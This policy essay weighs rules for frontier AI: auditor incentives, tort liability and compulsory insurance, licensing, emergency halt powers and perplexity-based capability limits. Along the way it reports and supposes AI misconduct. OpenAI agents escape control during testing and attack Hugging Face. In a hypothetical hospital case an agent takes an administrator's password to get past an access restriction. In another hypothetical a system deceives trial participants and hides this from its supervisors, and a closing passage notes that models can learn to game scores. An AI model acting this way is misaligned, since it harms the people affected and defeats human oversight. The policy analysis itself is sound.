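The weak point of the FRONTIER Act is its standard, which would require an IVO to weigh a model's anticipated benefits, such as possible new medicines, against a small chance of mass death. Two honest organizations could reach opposite answers, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which would give auditors more definite criteria to check. The summary does not explain what happens to a developer whose precautions an IVO finds inadequate but not imminently dangerous.

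ARI's design deals better with these incentives. Developers' fees would pass through a government fund, no verifier could depend too heavily on one developer, and verifiers would rotate. But the plan depends on government expertise. ARI thinks officials can maintain it and expects them to run short of time before they run short of skill, which is optimistic given CAISI's current budget. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to match private salaries and because they do not want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. ARI models its plan on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, but resident examiners can fail too. The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that its supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

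Under the White House timetable, companies hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. The auditors could spend January helping to design the tests they will later apply, but they would then be checking their own work. Stan points out that the timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish. The deadline will show whether six companies can find auditors at short notice, but signed contracts will not yet provide evidence about safety.

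A working auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, because otherwise careless firms will undercut careful ones. Desai (2026), whose company offers accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Both would gain from rules that shut out cheaper competitors, but the argument is still sound, because a company that needs only to have an auditor has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

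### Empty certificates or no auditors

The strongest objection to an early mandate is that it would create demand for certificates before anyone could issue good ones. Credit-rating agencies are the usual example. From 1975, American regulators wrote the agencies' ratings into financial rules, so many institutions needed rated bonds whether or not the ratings were accurate. The companies selling the bonds chose and paid the agencies. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

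A weak audit can give false assurance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 30 percent of developers have a serious safety flaw. A good audit catches 80 percent of the flawed developers, a weak one catches 10 percent, and neither fails a sound developer. A developer that passes the good audit has about an 8 percent chance of being flawed. One that passes the weak audit has about a 28 percent chance, only slightly below the original 30 percent. The weak audit is most harmful when customers or officials trust it as much as they would a good one.

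The ratings example is a poor argument for waiting. Moody's had been rating bonds for most of a century. Its methods for mortgage securities were newer and worked badly, which resembles the position of AI evaluators, but more time would not have changed who chose and paid the agency. The same is true of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, was large and experienced. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an unfavorable audit would have put both fees at risk. These cases support ARI's fee fund and a ban on selling advice to audit clients more than they support delay.

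People who want a mandate reply that voluntary demand may never produce enough auditors. It has in some industries, such as consumer products, where Underwriters Laboratories grew by testing for companies whose customers wanted proof of safety. But some frontier developers have few customers to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize selling to businesses. Voluntary audits also put the cost on careful companies while careless ones avoid it. That may be one reason a leading developer would welcome a mandate, as OpenAI did when it endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

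ARI's plan has a similar problem. Private verifiers would have no guaranteed work in the first phase, yet the second phase would begin only once enough of them exist. ARI accepts that the private market may never appear, and its system could run without one if Congress paid for enough examiners. If the market did not appear and Congress did not provide the money, there would be too few examiners of either kind.

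A mandate that takes effect after a delay avoids much of this dilemma. Illinois's governor signed the audit law almost 18 months before the first audits can fall due, so audit firms know that paid work is coming and have time to hire. The FRONTIER Act would make that work less certain by displacing state audit rules, although its own yearly audit would replace much of the lost demand. DLA Piper reports that Virginia is moving more slowly and has told officials to study whether IVOs are feasible.

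During the delay, regulators could find out how good the audits are. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the two agree. Regulators could also arrange for developers to plant known faults, such as a missing test record, without telling the auditors. If most auditors missed them, legislators would know not to give developers any legal benefit for passing an audit.

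Developers would also have to keep the evidence. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without records made at the time, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. An auditor in 2028 cannot reconstruct a release decision from 2027 if nobody saved the test logs or noted who approved it. Legislators could require such records well before they require an audit, because keeping them takes neither qualified auditors nor an agreed standard of safety.

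## Liability and insurance as an early rule

The records an auditor needs would also help anyone suing a developer, and courts can hear lawsuits before there are enough qualified auditors. Legislators who put liability first would be strengthening an existing rule, since tort law already lets injured people claim compensation from whoever harmed them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law America's default way of governing frontier AI, because developers are almost certainly liable for some harms already.

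### One harm under three doctrines

Suppose a software company builds an agent on a frontier model, and a hospital uses the agent to clear out old files. The agent runs into an access restriction, finds an administrator's password and deletes the records of current patients. A doctor who can no longer see one patient's allergies prescribes the wrong drug, and the patient dies. Her family sues the developer of the model.

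In a negligence case, the family must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. Most of the trial would be about what a careful developer would have done. If the developer had run the same tests as its competitors and none had revealed the behavior, the family would probably lose.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. American law recognizes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A family suing over a death would probably allege a design defect, and in many states they would have to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the death. That is hard when the developer cannot fully explain what the model did. They would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character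 Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that foreseeability still limits the rule. A tiger's owner pays when it bites a neighbor, but probably not when the neighbor trips over it while it is asleep, because tripping is not what makes tigers dangerous. The family would have a good argument here, because evading restrictions is one of the main things people fear from AI agents. But courts have not yet treated AI development as abnormally dangerous,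 and a legislature that wanted this result would do better to write it into a statute.

### Why some scholars would start here

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the best-known case for putting liability at the center of AI policy. A developer that trains a risky model gets the profits while strangers bear much of the risk, which economists call a negative externality. The usual remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax works well for carbon emissions because each ton does about the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability suits AI better, because officials could not say how much to tax a training run, but people can often trace the harm to a particular system and developer.

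Strict liability also requires no technical standard, because the developer chooses its own precautions and has a reason to look for better ones.

An invented example shows why Weil prefers strict liability to negligence. A developer thinks of a new test that would cost $3 million and cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. The test would prevent $6 million of expected harm, so a strictly liable developer would run it. In a negligence case, a court is unlikely to call a developer careless for omitting a test that nobody else knows about. The developer would then expect to pay no damages whether or not it ran the test, and could save $3 million by skipping it. This matters more for AI than for most industries, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, and the most valuable precautions may still have to be invented.

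Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law as a useful supplement until governments had proper regulation. They worried that strict liability might discourage innovation whose benefits go to society at large. Weil answers that governments can subsidize those benefits directly, and that excusing developers from paying for accidents is a poorly targeted subsidy. He is right that it is poorly targeted, but a legislature that passes strict liability may not also pass the direct subsidy.

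### Damages for a near miss

An AI catastrophe could be so large that no court could collect the damages. Weil's most unusual proposal is for courts to charge for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

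American law is a long way from allowing this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court also said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice, but a state legislature cannot overrule the Supreme Court on due process.

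The example also assumes that a smaller accident will come first, as Weil acknowledges. If only one such deployment in ten leads to a lawsuit of this kind, the developer expects to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but few developers could pay $20 billion.

Someone would also have to produce the 0.2 percent estimate. Weil points out that regulators need the same kind of estimate to decide how strict a rule should be, and that a jury makes its estimate later, after seeing how the system failed. Jurors have more information by then, but people who know an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was. Regulators can also correct a bad estimate for the whole industry, while two juries could reach very different figures for the same model.

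### Slow cases, missing proof and shared blame

A serious lawsuit takes years, and several generations of models may come out before it ends. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, even before a court has awarded anything, so he wants legislators to set the rules in advance. That would work for a developer with competent lawyers and patient investors, but it would do less to restrain one that expects to win the race to powerful AI before any case reaches a jury.

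Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove what caused the harm. In the hospital example, the proof is in the agent's logs, which the developer or the software company holds. Causation would be harder to prove for a bioweapon. If a terrorist used a chatbot along with textbooks and a trained accomplice, a court would have to decide whether the attack would have failed without the chatbot. A victim who does not know an AI system was involved, like the Philadelphia police when they received Claude's false tip, cannot sue.

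The hospital case also has at least three possible defendants, since the hospital gave the agent access to live records and the software company may have removed a safeguard. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company deploying it. Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that another defendant was at fault.

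*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes joint and several liability for highly capable, general and autonomous AI, which means that victims can collect the full amount from any responsible party. Suppose a court puts the loss at $50 million and finds the developer 20 percent responsible and its customer, a software company, 80 percent responsible, but the software company has only $1 million. If each defendant owed just its own share, the victims would get $11 million. Under joint and several liability they would get $50 million, $49 million of it from the developer. The developer would have a strong reason to check what its customers were doing with the model, though it might also stop selling to small firms.

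Some harms fall outside all of these doctrines. Weil's example is a company that publishes a model openly and helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which makes an American rival rush to release something dangerous. No court would hold the first company responsible. He also concedes that liability does little about developers in countries that will not enforce foreign judgments, or about political disinformation, where no particular person has a claim.

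### When the harm is larger than the company

The most serious objection to relying on liability is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A developer with only $5 billion would go bankrupt after paying that much, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. Victims and taxpayers would bear the other $95 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $20 million a year would save society an average of $80 million a year after its cost, but adopting it would leave the developer $15 million a year worse off.

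Google's parent company could pay $100 billion, so for the largest developers the problem of unpayable damages begins at a higher figure. The problem is worst for new companies with powerful models and little money. Strict liability would therefore have the most effect on the developers with the most to lose, while a reckless start-up could ignore most of it. A large company could also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent pay.

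### What compulsory insurance would change

Many drivers could not pay for a serious crash, and most American states require them to carry insurance. Weil would require AI developers to do the same, with the required cover rising as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could not deploy the model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead.

Suppose the law requires the developer in the example to buy $20 billion of cover. The insurer expects to pay out an average of $20 million a year, so it charges at least that much. A precaution that costs $8 million a year and halves the risk would cut the premium by about $10 million, so the developer would save money by adopting it. Without insurance, the developer would not adopt the precaution, because it would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $2.5 million a year. Insurance also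 makes the developer pay every year, which gives its managers a reason to take a remote disaster seriously even if they do not believe it will happen.

Insurance can encourage precautions only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took them and how much they reduced the risk. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but AI insurers have almost no records of large losses. If an insurer cannot tell whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, the fair premium for $20 billion of cover could be anything from $2 million to $200 million. Car crashes are also mostly independent, whereas one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week.

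Insurers have been retreating from AI risks, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market for AI cover. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through ordinary business policies for injury claims and professional mistakes. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic told investors in its October filing to go public that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is small next to the harms that worry legislators. Given these reports, an immediate requirement for $20 billion of cover might operate as a ban. Some people would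 welcome a ban, but legislators should decide on it openly rather than leave the decision to underwriters.

The nuclear industry offers a way around the shortage. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and limited their liability for an accident. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout treats this as a precedent for AI and recommends strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance for developers of frontier models. He expects insurers to study how accidents might happen, monitor developers and advise them on prevention, as they have done for nuclear plants.

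Weil opposes the limit. Engineers knew how to make nuclear plants safe and regulators could make operators comply, so he thinks the public could reasonably accept the remaining risk. Nobody knows how to do this for very capable AI, and he wants developers to bear all the risk. In the example, a $20 billion limit would leave the public with $80 million of the $100 million expected loss, even if the developer could pay for all the harm. But without a limit, insurance may be unavailable, and a developer with $5 billion would then bear only $5 million of that loss. A limit therefore makes sense for a small developer that would otherwise be uninsurable, but much less sense for a company that could pay from its own assets.

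Strict liability may also hurt victims. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it could greatly raise the cost of insuring people against injury, which would leave them worse off unless the gain in safety outweighed the added cost. This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to every bad answer from a chatbot. It is a weaker reason not to use strict liability to prevent catastrophes, because the gain in safety could be very large.

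### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies, and misled customers and the public about its safeguards. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

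The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53. Bonta could act without a new AI statute, which supports the argument that courts are ready to start. The nuisance claim is a less obvious fit, because public nuisance began with things like blocked roads and foul smells. A judge will have to decide whether unsafe experiments on internet-connected computers belong in the same category.

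Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of those incidents counted as a violation, the penalties would total a little over $400,000. If each misleading statement to a customer counted, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting misleading marketing materials separately.

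OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but if the problem is common, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

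The case also shows how much a plaintiff depends on information. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. Bonta learned the larger number through an investigation that used subpoenas, and he complains that OpenAI still refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An injured company with an ordinary lawyer would have had less information.

### Other suits

Florida had sued first, in June, and its case tests more of the traditional doctrines. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a ten-count complaint whose grounds include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to be personally liable. That would partly address the problem of bankruptcy, because a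 manager who could lose his own money has a reason to be careful even when the company has little left to lose.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October over harm to ChatGPT's users, mostly under consumer protection laws. Some also asked the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A single state judge who granted this request would set frontier policy for the whole country, with no technical staff and only the evidence that the two sides chose to present.

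Private groups have also gone to court. On 29 September a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction and relies on several of the year's incidents, including the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip. These suits are too recent to show how courts will rule, but they are evidence that existing law lets people bring such cases. The consumer suits have a promising precedent, since similar claims won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

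### The directive Europe dropped

The European Commission tried to make AI liability cases easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

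A revised Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions for technically complex cases. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to property or lost data. The family in the hospital example could use it, but the hospital and a company in Hugging Face's position could not, so the directive leaves out many of the likely victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent.

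### Trading lawsuits for audits

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they obtain certification or disclose information about their models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would let developers volunteer for certification by private bodies under government supervision, and would shield certified developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. An early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a defense against claims for injury and property damage. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish specified information about their models.

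Developers may resist audits because the findings, like candid incident reports, could help someone sue them. Offering liability protection in exchange for audits would give even reluctant developers a reason to let auditors in. It would also make the cost of an accident predictable, which insurers need.

But a complete shield removes the main advantage of liability. A certified developer has no financial reason to adopt a precaution that the certifier does not require, however cheap, and it has a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Since a 2008 Supreme Court decision, American law has largely shielded makers of the riskiest medical devices from state claims over a device's design once the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. At the time, the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and could refuse it. AI auditors, by contrast, have no agreed standard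 to apply and usually no power to refuse anything.

Trial lawyers and consumer groups generally fight such shields, as they did in 2020 when Senate Republicans proposed protecting businesses from lawsuits over Covid-19. Weil's objection to limits on liability also applies here, since a shield moves the risk of catastrophe from developers to the public. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a more modest bargain. Developers of the most powerful systems would face strict liability unless they qualified for a safe harbor, for instance by showing that the expected harm was negligible. Developers in the safe harbor would still be liable for negligence, so victims could sue those who were careless.

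### Whether liability can come first

Strict liability for a defined set of harms doesn't require an agency, an auditor or a safety standard, so a legislature could pass it immediately. It is also the only candidate rule that rewards a developer for inventing a precaution that no regulator has thought of. These are good reasons to adopt it early, at least for harms that developers can afford to pay for.

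Strict liability would not work well alone, though, because victims have to know there is someone to sue. A duty to tell victims and preserve an agent's logs would help a hospital or police department more than a change from negligence to strict liability. Both belong in the same statute, but if legislators can pass only one, it should be the notification and logging duty. A negligence standard depends even more on other rules, since courts would judge a developer's care partly by published safety frameworks and incident reports. Bonta is already using OpenAI's policies and statements in this way.

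Liability cannot be the main rule for the worst catastrophes, whichever order the rules are passed in, because there would not be enough money to compensate the victims, and compensation would be a poor remedy even if there were. Insurance would help with harms between everyday ones and these catastrophes, but only gradually. A legislature could start by requiring an amount of cover that insurers are willing to sell today, then raise it as incident reports give insurers losses and near misses to study. It would have to pass a rule requiring those reports first.

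## Licences, emergency powers and bans as the first step

Some people want the first rule to give officials the power to stop dangerous models, because compensation comes too late for the worst catastrophes and warnings are of little use to officials who cannot act on them. They argue that if officials wrongly hold back a safe model, its developer can release it a few months later, but officials cannot undo a pandemic that a wrongly allowed model helped someone start. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because delay can also do permanent harm. For example, a patient could die waiting for a treatment that the delayed model would have found.

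A law could require developers to get a licence in advance, or give officials an emergency power to halt a model once they find a danger. It could also set a capability limit, allowing development only up to a certain level of ability or at a certain speed, or ban a whole class of systems regardless of the developer's precautions.

An applicant for a licence has to show that a model is safe, whereas an official issuing an emergency order has to show that it is dangerous. Today's tests are better at showing danger than safety, but the official has to learn of the danger in time to act.

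### Permission before release

According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require testing before any licensing. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could not deploy it without taking part in a federal testing program. The core duty is to take the tests, whether or not the model passes. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, officials could demand the model's code, weights and training data, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill's text on Congress.wiki calls for a later plan that would use the test results to recommend standards and licensing requirements.

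Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would make licensing the first step. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that independent verification organisations (IVOs) would do the testing. Licensing would therefore depend on IVOs, and very few exist yet.

Any such law also has to specify what happens when evaluations are late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes an OpenAI blueprint that is milder than licensing. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If an agency could evaluate 20 models a year and developers submitted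 30, a deadline rule would harm the public because ten models a year would be released unevaluated. Licensing would instead harm developers and their customers, because the queue would grow by ten models a year and after two years a new applicant would have to wait a year.

More money would shorten the queue. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Those reviewers already had clinical trials, an established way of finding out whether a medicine works. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would give CAISI $300 million over three years, but hiring more people would not by itself give it an agreed test for whether a model is safe enough.

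A licence that applies at release also does nothing about theft or internal deployment. A licence to train would cover both, but there is no model to test before training, so officials could judge only the developer's security, plans and record. Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before its first internal or external use, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

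### Emergency orders

ARI has published one of the more detailed designs for an emergency power. A senior official in an office named by statute could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release, to add a specific safeguard, or to recall a model already in service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force while the court decided, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough, so the government would not have to show that harm was more likely than not.

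ARI expects officials to use this power rarely, because each developer would already have to state in its safety framework when it must stop. The developer would have to halt during any dispute about whether a safeguard was adequate.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give developers less protection at the start than ARI's proposal, which would make the government go to court within three days. The Act leaves it to the developer to object. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model for 45 days after a preliminary finding, then for 90 days after a full written one, and could renew the suspension only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the suspension, and could then go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes.

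In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Department of Homeland Security would issue orders under the act, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*).

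Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was much narrower. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that only a judge in Washington could halt a model, and only for an imminent catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. After other safety advocates made similar complaints, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

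| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Danger required |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Named senior officials, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Possible catastrophic harm |
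| Anthropic's October draft | A judge in Washington | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The SAFE AI Act wording comes from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that phrases like this call for judgment rather than measurement, and that officials would have to interpret them under pressure. Counting deaths is more precise, but officials would still have to decide what counts as "imminent". The Hugging Face attack fell far below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so to invoke the Act, an official would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something much worse. An order could not have prevented the attack anyway, because OpenAI itself learned of it only days later.

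The word "imminent" also excludes many of the disasters that worry people most. Suppose a 45-day halt would cost a developer and its customers $5 billion, and the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. The halt is worth its cost if it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing the disaster, but hardly any judge would accept such a small chance as evidence of imminent danger. A law that did accept it would let officials halt nearly any powerful new model. Emergency orders therefore suit dangers that are already fairly obvious. For an unlikely but enormous danger, government needs a rule that applies before anyone has specific evidence.

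Officials can have the power and the evidence to act and still not do so. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it left the planes in service while Boeing worked on one. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, and the agency grounded the planes three days later. A written rule requiring officials to act or explain why not might have helped. An AI law could similarly require officials to announce a decision on whether to act within a few days of certain events, such as a model copying itself outside the company.

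Support for these powers has grown quickly. In early 2025, RAND's panel rated government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising measures. By September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, in a draft bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making an emergency power the first step. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary of Commerce could issue halting orders almost immediately, but most other parts of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. During that time the Secretary would have to rely on voluntary testing, whistleblowers and whatever incidents companies reported under other laws, so officials might not know when to issue an order.

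### What Washington and Beijing already do

Federal review of new models is voluntary under the June 2026 executive order, but three accounts suggest it is stricter in practice. In a report his office shared in July, Rep. Ted Lieu cited recent White House "clampdowns" on models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

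These accounts agree with one another, but they are weak evidence about whether licensing works. When the criteria are unspecified, outsiders cannot tell whether a delay prevented harm, punished a company or wasted a month. The accounts do show that government can delay a release without a licensing statute, probably because frontier developers want government contracts and goodwill.

They also change the argument about political misuse. Critics reasonably fear that a president could use a shutdown power against a company that displeased him, but an informal veto is easier to abuse than a statutory one because there is no written finding to challenge and no deadline for lifting it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to state the basis for each order and send it to Congress. It would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model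 because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from arbitrary treatment, but the government would lose some of its present freedom to act on weaker evidence. Hashim's complaint about Anthropic's draft is a version of the same concern. Court review would not remove the danger of misuse either, because judges often defer to the government on national security and a developer could lose 45 days before winning its case.

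China has the longest experience of approval before launch. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Officials can hold up a filing, so the requirement works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. DeepSeek's place on Sexton's list of frontier developers suggests that a government with enough officials assigned to the work can run an approval system at this scale without stopping the industry.

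But Chinese officials were mostly checking whether models avoided forbidden content. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and the standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". A few hundred questions can test for forbidden topics far more easily than for the ability to help with a weapon or escape control. The rules also exempt models that are not offered to the public, so they do not cover internal deployment. China's example therefore supports both the claim that licensing is administratively possible and the fear that a government will use licences to control speech.

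### Limits on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

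Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four words of a passage. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and larger models trained on more data usually score lower. A limit would therefore bar developers from going below a set perplexity unless they proved that their safeguards were good enough.

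On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

The first and third objections are connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a developer at the perplexity limit would have a reason to invest in it. Because this training rewards high scores, it can also teach a model to get them without doing the task properly.

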